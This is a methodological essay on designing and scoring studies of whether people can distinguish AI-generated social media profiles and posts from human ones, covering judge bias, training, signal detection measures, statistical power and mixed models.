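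Two people judging the same profile agreed slightly more often than they would have by guessing (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement). They must have shared some reasons, and since their accuracy was so low, some of those reasons must have been bad. The researchers compared the features that made people suspect AI with the features that AI-written profiles had. To identify nonsense, repetition and grammatical errors, they used labels from another 1,300 people, who did not have to say who wrote the profiles.

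| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that judges suspected AI | Change in the odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | +11% | +23% |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Conversational words | −5% | −10% |
| Grammatical errors | +5% | −15% |
| Unusual pairs of words | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |

People were right to suspect nonsense and repetition, though they gave repetition too little weight. But they also suspected grammatical errors, unusual phrases and long words, all of which were more common in the human profiles. They trusted profiles that mentioned family or used "I", though neither feature helped distinguish human profiles from AI-generated ones. These other beliefs cancelled out the benefit of noticing nonsense and repetition. A rule that flagged a profile as AI-generated if anyone had labelled it nonsensical or repetitive would have been right 58.8 per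 cent of the time.

The agreement was weak, so each answer depended mostly on the particular judge or moment. Even weak agreement matters in a study with many judges, because a large group cancels out individual errors but not shared ones. If 25 judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority vote will be right about 85 per cent of the time. If they all believe that machines make spelling mistakes, the majority will mistake a careless human typist for a machine every time, and adding another hundred judges won't help.

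A forger can exploit this. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which generated profiles people would take for human, then kept the top 20 per cent. People judged 66 per cent of these to be human, compared with 52 per cent of human-written profiles.

Milička and colleagues found a similar shared habit with a newer model. Participants who had no feedback tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, and their odds of being right were about eight times as high when it was. The more confident they were, the less often they were right, and they did worse than chance at the highest confidence rating, so a judge's confidence can't replace a test of her ability.

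### Training and feedback

A few minutes of instruction has usually had little effect. Clark and colleagues gave people either written advice, examples with explanations, or pairs of labelled texts to compare. According to Milička and colleagues, only the examples produced a significant improvement, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) puts accuracy after training at about 55 per cent. English-language teachers did better with student essays, improving from 61 to 67 per cent after a little exposure and some self-training, according to the survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024).

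Judges can also be trained by giving them feedback after every answer, which lets them find the useful clues for themselves. Milička and colleagues randomly assigned participants to learn the right answer either after each pair of passages or only at the end. The group with immediate feedback was right 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for the other group. Its odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 per cent from one pair to the next, while the other group showed no sign of improvement. The immediate-feedback group also relied less on which passage was easier to read, and none of its members were consistently wrong, as a few people in the other group were.

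Jakesch and colleagues had also told half of the 1,000 people who judged freelancers' profiles the correct answer each time, but it made no difference. Those people were right 51.2 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that they had less to learn. The freelancers' profiles came from a model trained on thousands of real ones, while the Czech passages came from a standard chatbot set to choose the most probable next word each time, which encourages repetition. In one example, a mushroom expert says he loves mushrooms, then their smell, their shape and their colours, sentence after sentence. The Czech participants also saw a real and a generated passage side by side with labels, which makes the contrast easy to notice.

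The 65 per cent result therefore shows that people can quickly learn the habits of one model with one setting. To find out whether participants had learned something more general, the researchers would have had to switch models halfway through.

The most relevant experiments on social media accounts are in *Improving Social Bot Detection Through Aid And Training* (Kenny et al., 2023), where judges classified 60 Twitter personas. A warning about bots had no effect, but a training video on how to recognise them helped, and showing judges a computer-generated bot score helped even more. The larger benefit from the score isn't surprising, because computer programs had also supplied the "right" answers, so the score gave judges a strong hint about how the researchers would mark them. The video is better evidence that people can improve, although it too may have taught them to look for the features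 the programs use.

Whether to train the judges depends on the purpose of the test. Ordinary users get no training, so a study of public deception shouldn't provide any. A researcher who claims that nobody can identify her personas should give judges every chance to learn, then test them on accounts they haven't seen. Practice items without feedback are harmless in either case. Mink and colleagues had every participant rate five practice profiles to get used to the task, and excluded those ratings from the analysis.

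### Attention, payment and chatbots

Some paid judges click through without reading. Their random answers pull the measured accuracy towards 50 per cent, as mislabelled accounts do. This makes personas look more convincing than they are, so researchers include attention checks to catch careless judges.

Milička and colleagues used a good attention check. After three of the pairs, they asked what the texts had been about, with options such as "desert" and "libraries", and they dropped the 33 people out of 291 who got any of these questions wrong. Anyone who had read the passages could answer, however bad they were at recognising AI. A check that requires judges to classify an account correctly is riskier, because it removes judges who are bad at the task along with those who are careless, and so raises the average score. *Duped by Bots* avoided most of this problem by using the profiles of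 Elizabeth Warren and Mike Pence, whom nearly any American would recognise as real people.

Dawkins and colleagues kept only 2,212 of the 3,640 answers (61 per cent) in their study of ordinary GPT-4o. When researchers discard that many answers, they should report accuracy both before and after the exclusions, and should have set the rule for excluding answers before looking at the results.

Long tests might also tire people. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30. But they collected 2,318 judgments in total, so at most 77 people could have reached a thirtieth item. Kenny et al. saw no sign of fatigue over the 52 profiles in *Duped by Bots*.

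Paying for accuracy didn't improve results in the dating experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. The researchers offered half of the participants a $3 bonus, on top of a basic $1.40, if they got at least nine of twelve profiles right. The bonus group was right 51.6 per cent of the time, no better than the others. Trying harder doesn't help people who look for the wrong clues. Russell and colleagues instead got careful work by paying $2 an article and requiring a paragraph of explanation for each answer.

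A bonus also gives judges a reason to cheat by pasting the text into a chatbot or a commercial detector. How much this would distort the results depends on the material. In Russell and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o correctly flagged all 30 of the articles it had written and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the human ones, so a judge who copied its answers would have looked like an expert. But it flagged only two of the 30 articles that o1-pro had written in its more human style. Dawkins and colleagues found that GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right about 94.5 per cent of the time when ordinary GPT-4o had written the generated tweets from a summary of the topic, but 49.4 per cent of the time after they fine-tuned the model.

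If one judge in ten used GPTZero on the easier tweets and the other nine guessed, average accuracy would be about 54 per cent, and the researcher might conclude that people can spot AI slightly better than chance. She can make cheating harder by showing posts as images and recording when a judge leaves the page, but a judge with a second device can get round both. Asking judges to explain their answers helps less than it used to, since a chatbot can write the explanations too. It is worth asking judges afterwards whether they used any tools, and promising that the answer won't affect their pay.

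### Skilled judges behind an average at chance

Judges can average 50 per cent even when some of them aren't guessing. Suppose that out of 100 judges, ten are right 90 per cent of the time, ten have learned the wrong clues and are right 10 per cent of the time, and eighty guess. The average is 50 per cent. Both groups of ten can see a difference between real and generated accounts, and the second group would be right 90 per cent of the time if they reversed their answers. Several of the Czech participants who received no feedback were consistently wrong.

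Some top scorers on a single test will be lucky guessers, so a high score alone isn't enough to identify skilled judges. The 58 high scorers whose explanations Bouleimen and colleagues studied had each judged only about six pairs and needed five correct answers to qualify. If all 203 participants had had the same 61 per cent chance of judging each pair correctly, around 51 would still have scored that well. Most of the 58 may therefore have been no better than the rest, which makes their explanations weak evidence of how skilled judges decide.

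A retest on new accounts can distinguish skilled judges from lucky ones. In a hypothetical test, 1,000 judges each classify twenty accounts, half of them AI-generated. Twenty of the judges are skilled and right 90 per cent of the time, while the other 980 guess. The average accuracy is 50.8 per cent, which most people would call chance. About forty judges get fifteen or more right, but only half of those are skilled. The researcher then retests those forty on twenty new accounts. Nearly all of the skilled judges get fifteen or more right again, but there is only about a one-in-three chance that any of the lucky guessers will.

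The second set of accounts has to be new, or the judges may remember their earlier answers. Some of the accounts should also come from a different model, because a judge may know the habits of only one, like the expert who missed nearly everything o1-pro wrote. If the researcher can watch the retest in person or over a video call, she can also rule out anyone who relied on an AI detector. She should also invite back the judges who got five or fewer right, in case they noticed a real difference but mistook which accounts were AI.

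Even a few skilled judges would matter on a real platform, because they can reply to a post and warn other users that the account looks fake. But their warnings would help only if other users could distinguish them from the equally confident accusations of people who are guessing.

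## How should the answers be scored?

Most studies report the percentage of correct answers. That figure depends on how well judges can tell generated accounts from real ones, but also on what proportion of the accounts were generated and how readily judges answer "generated". Judges with some skill can therefore score below 50 per cent.

### The chance level depends on the mix

The cycling test had a chance level of 50 per cent because it used equal numbers of each kind. More generally, if a share *p* of the accounts is generated and a judge who can't tell the difference answers "generated" a share *q* of the time, then on average

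chance accuracy = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

When a test has unequal numbers of generated and real accounts, the score expected by chance depends on how often the judge answers "generated". If 85 per cent of the accounts are generated and she answers "generated" 40 per cent of the time, her expected score by chance is 0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60, or 43 per cent.

Both Notre Dame experiments, the live one on Mastodon and the later survey, found an accuracy of 42 per cent. For the live one, Radivojevic and colleagues don't state what share of the judged accounts were bots, but they give the accuracy, precision and recall for each language model, and those figures together imply a mix of about 71 bots to 29 people. That is also what one would expect from 30 bots and an average of 12 people per round. (It means that all three models took part in every round, although the university's news article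 gave each model its own.) Out of every 100 judgments, the answers were roughly as follows:

| | Called a bot | Called human |
|---|---|---|
| 71 bots | 16 | 55 |
| 29 people | 3 | 26 |

The participants called only 19 per cent of the accounts bots. Random guessing at that rate would have been right about 37 per cent of the time, and the participants did better. They correctly identified 23 per cent of the bots (the hit rate) and mistook 9 per cent of the real users for bots (the false alarm rate). They missed most of the bots, but they were more than twice as likely to suspect an account if it was a bot.

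The survey result is worse. The live study's "false negative rate" of 55 per cent is clearly a share of all answers (it is the 55 in the table above), which supports reading the survey's 49 per cent the same way, leaving 9 per cent for humans mistaken for bots. Radivojevic and colleagues don't give the mix among the replies that people saw, though bots wrote about 85 per cent of the full dataset. What the scores imply depends on that mix:

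| Share of replies by bots | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 23% | 44% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| 85% | 42% | 60% | 46.5% |

Guessing would score at least 42 per cent whatever the mix. Rounding aside, the survey's judges therefore did no better than guessing, and they did worse if the first five replies had the same mix as the whole dataset. There is a real difference between the two experiments, even though their scores match.

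A simple remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage right on generated accounts and the percentage right on real ones. Guessing gives 50 per cent on this measure whatever the mix of accounts, and the result in the live study is 57. Precision (the share of "generated" labels that are correct) and F1 (which combines precision with the hit rate) don't solve the problem, because both change with the mix. Labelling every reply in the Notre Dame dataset as a bot's would give an F1 of 0.92 out of 1. *Represented but misread* (2026), in which language models judged 239 generated chats and only 61 human ones, avoids the problem by using measures calculated separately for each kind of text.

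### Sensitivity and response bias

Balanced accuracy still depends on both a judge's skill and her caution. A judge who calls nearly every account "real" will score close to 50 per cent, however well she can tell real users from AI personas. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, provides separate measures of skill and caution.

The theory assumes that each account gives the judge an impression of how machine-like it is. These impressions vary from account to account, forming one bell curve for real accounts and another, equally wide, for generated ones. If the judge can see any difference, the generated curve sits further towards the machine-like end. She answers "generated" when an impression is more machine-like than her threshold. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Response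 bias, *c*, is how far her threshold is from the midpoint between the two centres.

Researchers can't observe the impressions, but they can work out both numbers from the hit rate and the false alarm rate. They use the function *z*, which turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so *z*(0.5) is 0. About 84 per cent of it lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so *z*(0.84) is about 1, and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Then

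d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Anna's hit rate was 70 per cent and her false alarm rate was 40 per cent. Her d′ is therefore 0.52 − (−0.25), or about 0.78. Her *c* is −0.14, which means she leans slightly towards answering "generated". A judge who has no leaning and sees equal numbers of each kind will be right 69 per cent of the time with a d′ of 1, and 84 per cent of the time with a d′ of 2.

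Ben is harder to score because he made no false alarms, and *z*(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of accounts of each kind. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, applies this correction to every participant. Ben's hit rate becomes 3.5/11 and his false alarm rate 0.5/11, which gives a d′ of 1.22 and a *c* of 1.08. Anna's corrected d′ is 0.70. Both were right about 13 of the 20 accounts, but Ben seems to be the better judge, held back by his reluctance to label accounts as AI. With only ten accounts of each kind, that conclusion is fragile, because a single false alarm would have cut his d′ to 0.62, below Anna's.

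Separating sensitivity from *c* is particularly useful when researchers train their judges, because people who have just seen a lot of fakes may just become more suspicious. The training session in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) used 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, so the researchers checked whether the analysts had merely learned to say "AI" more often. The analysts had become better at telling the two apart, at least for images. Their sensitivity rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while *c* moved by only 0.12 towards "AI", a shift that could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

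### A score near 50 per cent with a strong leaning

Rossi, Mukkamala and colleagues (2022) tested profile cards in *Are Deep Learning-Generated Social Media Profiles Indistinguishable from Real Profiles?*, and the overall score looks like random guessing. They recruited 375 American Twitter users through Mechanical Turk in May 2022. Each participant saw four profiles, drawn at random from nine real and nine generated ones, and labelled each one "bot" or "human". Every card showed a post about the war in Ukraine.

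For the generated profiles, the researchers took faces from a website that produces pictures of people who don't exist, used a script to draw names from a list, and used GPT-3 to summarise news articles about the war. The real profiles belonged mainly to verified journalists, celebrities, pundits and politicians. All 18 profiles showed white men with common English names, and the researchers hid each post's time, likes and reposts.

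| | Generated profiles | Real profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly, on average | 18.2% | 79.7% |
| Hardest profile | 10.0% | 58.5% |
| Easiest profile | 27.4% | 91.4% |

Average accuracy over the 18 profiles was 48.9 per cent. The hit rate was 18.2 per cent and the false alarm rate 20.3 per cent, so d′ is −0.91 − (−0.83), or about −0.08, and *c* is about 0.87. The judges showed no ability to tell the profiles apart and a strong bias towards "human", which they answered about four times out of five. They correctly identified 18.2 per cent of the generated profiles and 79.7 per cent of the human ones mostly because of this bias, so neither figure alone is good evidence of how deceptive the generated profiles were or how well people recognise one another.

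Recognising the real account holders probably doesn't explain why judges couldn't tell real accounts from generated ones. Rossi and colleagues removed heads of state, ministers and anyone whom several of the researchers recognised, and a judge who did recognise a face would have made fewer false alarms, which raises d′. The style of the real posts is a more likely explanation, because journalists' posts about a war read much like summaries of news articles. Ordinary users' posts might have been easier to tell from those of GPT-3, which is now long out of date.

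The judges also rated how likely each profile was to be a bot, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The averages were 3.19 for generated profiles and 3.26 for real ones. Rossi and colleagues read this as uncertainty, but the judges had labelled four profiles in five as human, so most of their ratings should have been below 3. Some may have misread the scale. Both the ratings and the labels show that the judges saw no difference between generated and real profiles. Yet 83 per cent of them said afterwards that the task was easy.

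Some papers, including *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, measure bias with β instead of *c*. The two are related by β = exp(*c* × d′), and a β of 1 means no bias. When d′ is zero, β is therefore always 1, however lopsided the answers are. For Rossi and colleagues' judges, β would be 0.94, which looks like almost no bias. Because d′ is so often near zero in tests of personas, *c* is the safer choice.

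### When leaning towards "real" is sensible

Response bias isn't necessarily a failing. A judge who thinks that fakes are rare should accuse few accounts, because most of her accusations would be wrong. If *p* is the share of accounts that she believes are generated, and an error of either kind is equally bad, the threshold that gives her the most correct answers is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / d′.

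If Anna has a d′ of 0.78 and believes that one account in five is generated, her optimal criterion is about 1.8. She would then flag 8 per cent of the generated accounts and between 1 and 2 per cent of the real ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, she would score 53 per cent, and a reader who looked only at that score would wrongly conclude that she could barely tell them apart.

The instructions can therefore change the score a great deal without changing what judges notice. *Represented but misread* told its model judges that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts were AI-written, a change expected to affect their bias but not their sensitivity. Raising the stated share from 20 to 80 per cent should make an ideal judge's odds that any given text is AI-written 16 times higher. Researchers with human judges could do the same to check whether d′ is independent of bias in their own experiments.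 They should at least report what they told the judges about the share of AI-written texts.

### Comparing single-label and paired scores

A paired task is easier than a single-label task, so a score of 60 per cent on a paired task shows less skill than the same score on a single-label task. Signal detection theory gives a way to convert between the two kinds of score.

In a paired task, the judge compares two impressions and picks the more machine-like account as the generated one. The impressions differ by d′ on average, but both vary at random, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. In a single-label task, an unbiased judge puts her threshold midway between the curves, only half of d′ from the centre of each. If Φ is the reverse of *z*, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion, then

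paired accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

unbiased single-label accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

The Georgetown study of political posts used pairs, and SMC España puts its overall accuracy at 58.6 per cent. *z*(0.586) is 0.217, and multiplying by √2 gives a d′ of about 0.31. Judges with that sensitivity and no leaning would get about 56 per cent of single posts right. The Reddit discussions that Bouleimen and colleagues showed side by side convert in the same way:

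| Paired test | Paired accuracy | d′ | Equivalent single-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown, all posts | 58.6% | 0.31 | 56% |
| Bouleimen and colleagues, all discussions | 61% | 0.40 | 58% |
| Bouleimen and colleagues, GPT-4o | 66% | 0.58 | 61% |
| Bouleimen and colleagues, Llama 3 70B | 56% | 0.21 | 54% |

Converting scores to a common scale can show that two results agree even when their raw percentages differ. When Dawkins and colleagues had people label single tweets, 61 per cent of the answers were right in the test with ordinary GPT-4o, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-4o's Reddit discussions. On the common scale, the two results are almost identical if the tweet judges did not strongly favour one answer. If they did, their sensitivity was higher than their accuracy suggests.

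These conversions are approximate because they assume that the judge's impressions of the two accounts vary independently, which isn't quite true when both are about the same topic. A post about a car crash may seem less machine-like than one about a new phone, whoever wrote it. If both posts in a pair are about the crash, the topic doesn't affect the comparison, but it can mislead a judge who sees one post at a time. The Georgetown judges might therefore have scored below 56 per cent on single posts. On the other hand, a judge who reads one post in each pair and barely glances at the other benefits less from seeing pairs than the formula assumes.

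Paired tasks remove the bias towards answering "real", but people can still favour whichever item comes first. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which studies a version of the Turing test, accounts for this by scoring which position the judge picks. When the judge has to find the AI's answer, "first" counts as a hit if the AI's answer came first and as a false alarm if it didn't, and *c* measures the preference for a position. The difference between the *z* values of the hit and false-alarm rates is √2 times the d′ for single items, so readers should check whether a paper has divided by √2 before they compare its d′ with one from a single-label test.

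### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

A yes-or-no answer shows what a judge does at one threshold. If she also says how sure she is, the researcher can see what she would have done at several. Suppose that Carla rates 100 generated and 100 real accounts on a four-point scale:

| | Definitely generated | Probably generated | Probably real | Definitely real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated accounts | 30 | 35 | 25 | 10 |
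| Real accounts | 10 | 25 | 35 | 30 |

If only "definitely generated" counts as an accusation, her hit rate is 30 per cent and her false alarm rate is 10 per cent. If "probably generated" counts too, the rates are 65 and 35 per cent. If everything except "definitely real" counts, they are 90 and 70 per cent. Her accuracy is 60, 65 and 60 per cent at the three thresholds, but d′ stays between 0.75 and 0.77, as it should if the theory describes her well.

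The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each threshold and joins the points from the bottom left corner to the top right. A judge who can't tell the accounts apart produces a diagonal line. The better the judge, the more the curve bulges towards the top left corner, where she would catch every generated account without a false alarm.

The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen generated account gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Carla's area is 0.69, which is also roughly the accuracy we would expect from her in a paired task, so the paired formula, d′ = √2 × *z*(area), works here too. *Represented but misread* calculates sensitivity this way. For Carla, the formula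 gives 0.70, slightly less than before, because joining so few points with straight lines leaves out part of the area under the curve.

An area below 0.5, or a negative d′, means judges rated the generated accounts as more human than the real ones. Rossi and colleagues' d′ of −0.08 is too close to zero to show that their judges noticed a difference between the two kinds of account and misinterpreted it.

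Rating scales also let researchers compare kinds of content without relying on one cutoff. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) asked participants to rate how likely it was that each social media post was AI-generated, then calculated sensitivity and bias for each type of post. People were best at recognising AI-generated posts that combined text with images and worst at recognising AI-generated text. They tended to suspect AI when the picture didn't match the words, a clue which text-only tests don't include.

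Researchers also need a rule for scoring "not sure" answers. *Socially fluent AI* reports them separately and leaves them out of d′, which is reasonable, but the score then covers only the accounts that judges were willing to classify. A judge who recognises four accounts out of twenty and is unsure of the other sixteen scores 100 per cent if the researcher drops the unsure answers. If she had to guess on those sixteen, she would average 60 per cent overall. Studies that drop such answers should report how many there were for each kind of account.

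### A weighted score that hid some skill

Confidence ratings can also mislead if researchers turn them into points carelessly. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 50 synthetic social media users to measure how much private information an AI system could infer from somebody's posts. To check that the material looked realistic, they had 104 people, nearly all between 18 and 30, rate ten photos each on a four-point scale like Carla's. Five of the photos were real and five were generated, and all were the kind people post, not profile pictures.

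A correct "definitely" earned one point, a correct "probably" half a point and a wrong answer nothing. The average score was 0.44, and Peng and colleagues describe the judges' discrimination as generally near chance. But a guesser's average on this scale depends on the confidence they state, ranging from 0.25 if they always say "probably" to 0.5 if they always say "definitely". A perfect judge who always says "probably" also gets 0.5, so that score could come from either perfect judgment or guessing.

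The judges said "definitely" in about 43 per cent of their correct answers. People guessing at random who said "definitely" equally often when they were right would have averaged about 0.36, well below the judges' 0.44. Ignoring confidence, the judges were right 61.4 per cent of the time, which is clearly better than chance for 1,040 answers. The study therefore doesn't show that the photos were indistinguishable from real ones, although they were harder to spot than many people would expect.

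### What an average over judges hides

The same study shows how much judges can differ. Peng and colleagues sorted them by how many of the ten photos they had called real. Twenty-five people, or 24 per cent, had extreme response bias, meaning they gave the same answer for at least nine photos. If people tossed a coin for each photo, only about 2 per cent would do that.

These 25 judges could hardly have scored well, however much they noticed. The test had five photos of each kind, so someone who gave the same answer for nine of the ten would get either four or six right, and someone who gave it for all ten would get exactly five. The other 79 judges must therefore have averaged between 62 and 68 per cent for the overall average to reach 61.4. The extreme group's weighted score was 0.34, compared with 0.47 for the 57 judges whose answers were balanced.

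Peng and colleagues grouped people who called nearly everything real with those who called nearly everything AI-generated, so we can't tell from the 24 per cent whether they leaned the same way. Their opposite biases would partly cancel out in an average of *c*. If half of a group had a *c* of +1 and the other half −1, the average would be zero, and the group would look unbiased even though everyone in it was biased.

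Pooling the answers of such a group also understates its sensitivity. Suppose two judges both have a d′ of 1, but one leans strongly towards "real" (*c* = 1) and the other strongly towards "generated" (*c* = −1). The first has a hit rate of 31 per cent and a false alarm rate of 7 per cent, and the second has 93 and 69 per cent. The averages are 62 and 38 per cent, which give a d′ of only 0.62. The d′ of −0.08 for Rossi and colleagues' judges also comes from pooled answers, so it could hide some judges who saw a difference.

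A researcher can avoid this by calculating d′ and *c* for each judge and averaging the results, if every judge has seen enough accounts. The four profiles per judge in Rossi and colleagues' experiment are far too few. Another option is a multilevel model, which estimates every judge's sensitivity and bias together and pulls estimates based on little data towards the group average. It can also allow for some accounts being harder to judge than others. With either method, researchers should publish the distribution of d′ and *c* across judges.

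## How many judges and accounts are enough?

Anna got 13 of the 20 cycling accounts right. Someone who tossed a coin for each account would do at least that well about 13 per cent of the time, so her score is only weak evidence that she can tell real cyclists from generated ones. The number of answers needed to settle the matter depends on how small an ability the researcher wants to detect and on how many accounts the answers cover. A thousand answers about nine accounts are much weaker evidence than a thousand answers about two hundred.

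### Power when every answer is independent

Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a real effect of a stated size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. For a balanced test with a chance level of 50 per cent and a true accuracy of *p*, the number of independent judgments needed is

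*n* = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − 0.5)².

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5 per cent test and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. If judges' true accuracy is 60 per cent, the researcher needs about 194 judgments. At 55 per cent she needs about 783, and at 52 per cent about 4,900. Halving the distance from chance roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed.

Many studies are far smaller than this. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated text, images or voices. Sixteen had fewer than fifty raters, and seven had fewer than ten. In one of the smallest, six runners and coaches judged half-marathon training plans and were right 67 per cent of the time. Ramos counts it among the 17 studies that cast doubt on whether people can beat chance, although 67 per cent would be one of the better scores in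 this literature if it held up in a larger sample.

### Several answers from one judge

The formula assumes that judgments are independent. In practice, each person usually judges several accounts, and some people are better judges than others. Someone who is right about the first account is therefore slightly more likely than the average judge to be right about the second.

The design effect shows how much this costs. If each judge gives *m* answers, and the correlation between two answers from the same judge is ρ, the researcher has to multiply the number of judgments by

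1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If each judge gives ten answers and the correlation between a judge's answers is 0.05, the design effect is 1.45. This raises the required number of judgments from 783 to about 1,135, and the number of judges from 79 to 114. Even a correlation this small corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in judges' true accuracies.

Asking each judge for more answers has diminishing returns. With sixty answers each, the design effect is 3.95, and the researcher needs about 3,090 judgments from 52 people. This halves the number of judges but nearly triples the total number of judgments.

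Ramos found that most of the 30 studies report only a pooled percentage, without each rater's accuracy, so readers can't work out the correlation between a rater's answers. The review therefore calculates its margins of error as if each rater had given one answer. That is too cautious, since ten answers with a correlation of 0.05 carry as much information as about seven independent ones. But the margins don't account for error from the choice of items.

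### Why more judges can't make up for too few accounts

Some accounts are easier to judge than others. Suppose that accuracy varies between accounts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that a researcher uses nine accounts. Even if she knew the exact accuracy for each one, their average would have a standard error of 15/√9, or 5 points, as an estimate for accounts in general. The 95 per cent margin would be about ±10 points.

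Adding more judges hardly reduces the margin of error. If the judges vary as before and each one sees all nine accounts, the margin is ±10.5 points with 100 judges, ±9.9 with 1,000 and ±9.8 with 10,000. If the true accuracy were 55 per cent, this test would detect it at most 17 per cent of the time, however many judges took part.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that the same limit applies to any experiment in which a sample of people respond to a sample of items. With a fixed number of items, statistical power levels off as participants are added, often well below 100 per cent. They say this surprises many researchers, which fits how studies are designed. The average lie-detection study, they note, had 80 participants but only 12 items to judge.

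Tests of AI-generated content often have the same weakness. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* used six original posts, each with eight altered versions. Its 856 judgments were right 49 per cent of the time, with a margin of about ±3 points if we treat them all as independent. But accuracy ranged from 37.5 per cent for one post to 67.7 per cent for another. After allowing for sampling error, that suggests a standard deviation between posts of roughly 11 points, which makes the margin at least ±9 points for LinkedIn posts in general. (The paper itself warns against generalising from differences among six posts.)

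A statistically significant result can be just as fragile. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, 12 of them after seeing a warning that software would check their work for AI. 251 judges then read pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the one "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece in 54.1 per cent of 1,999 comparisons. Tabach treats the comparisons as independent and gets a p-value of 0.0002.

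However, those 1,999 comparisons all drew on the same 41 documents, and the warning went to writers, not judges. If each writer's personal style shifts the chance of judges choosing their work, with a standard deviation of just over four percentage points, allowing for that alone would make the result non-significant. One or two of the twelve warned writers may simply have had a more natural style to begin with.

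Repeating such a study with new judges but the same documents would repeat any error that came from the choice of documents. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends using new items, and often more of them. It gives the example of the "risky shift", a once-popular finding in psychology that rested almost entirely on one set of items, later found to be highly unrepresentative.

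### More accounts without more work for each judge

A researcher can use hundreds of accounts without asking anyone to read them all. Judd and colleagues give the example of 30 participants who each respond to 15 items. Giving each participant a different set, instead of giving everyone the same 15, raises the total to 450 items with no extra work for the participants. This design always has more statistical power when items vary. If 450 items are too many to prepare, the researcher can divide the participants into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 items, for a total of 45.

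*Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations in which detecting small effects took more than 100 items, and warns that participants who have to rate them all may get tired and give poor answers. The Georgetown study had more than 2,000 political posts, which is plenty by this standard.

Simonsohn (2025), however, argues in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten items can be more than enough if researchers choose them well, because the purpose of using several is to check that an effect has the cause the researchers think it has. On this view, a consistent result across items matters more than a precise average. In one of Simonsohn's examples, students chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, Black partners' poses seemed to make no difference (students chose them 23 per cent of the time in one pose and 22 per cent in the other). But these averages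 hid large effects in opposite directions for individual partners. Students chose one man, for example, 47 per cent of the time in a closed pose and 13 per cent in an expansive one.

That argument works for a study of why people mistake generated accounts for real ones, but not for a claim that people are right 52 per cent of the time about accounts on Reddit, which is about an average over accounts the judges never saw. Simonsohn's advice to plot the result for every item is good in both cases, because an average of 50 per cent could come from accounts that all score near 50 per cent or from a mixture of accounts at 20 and 80 per cent.

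### Mixed models

Researchers can allow for judges and accounts together with a multilevel model, also called a mixed model. It combines fixed effects, such as the average accuracy, with random effects, which describe how much individual judges and accounts differ from the average. A simple version is

log-odds of a correct answer = *b* + judge effect + account effect.

The log-odds of 50 per cent is 0 and that of 55 per cent is about 0.2. If *b* is 0.2, Anna's effect is +0.3, and a particularly convincing account's effect is −0.4, then her log-odds of judging that account correctly are 0.1, or a 52.5 per cent chance. The software estimates how much the judge effects and the account effects vary, and uses both estimates to calculate the margin of error around *b*. The margin therefore applies to new judges and new accounts like those in the study.

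If a model leaves out the random effect for judges or for accounts, its results apply only to the judges or accounts in the test. Bouleimen and colleagues included a random effect for judges but none for posts in the main model of their Reddit discussions, so its margins of error apply only to the posts they used.

The model can separate skill from bias if the outcome is whether the judge answered "generated" instead of whether the judge was right. The fixed effect of interest is then how much an account's true kind changes the answer. (In a probit model, which uses the bell curve instead of log-odds, this difference is d′.) Each judge needs a random intercept, because some judges may say "generated" more readily than others, and a random slope, because some may be better at telling the two kinds apart.

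*Creating a digital poet* (2026) asked people to judge whether a human or an AI model had written poems. Its statistical analysis included random intercepts for participants and poems but no random slopes. It found almost no variation between participants in how readily they answered "human", but it can't show whether some were better judges than others because it treated them all as equally good.

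Random slopes can matter for items too. The LinkedIn study's main analysis compared how trustworthy people found human and altered posts, with random intercepts for participants and posts. It estimated the average difference with a margin of error of about 0.11 points on a five-point scale. But altering the posts lowered some posts' ratings and raised others', by up to half a point. The model had no random slope for posts to account for this variation, so the margin is probably too narrow.

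Six or nine accounts are too few to estimate the spread between accounts with any confidence, even with a mixed model.

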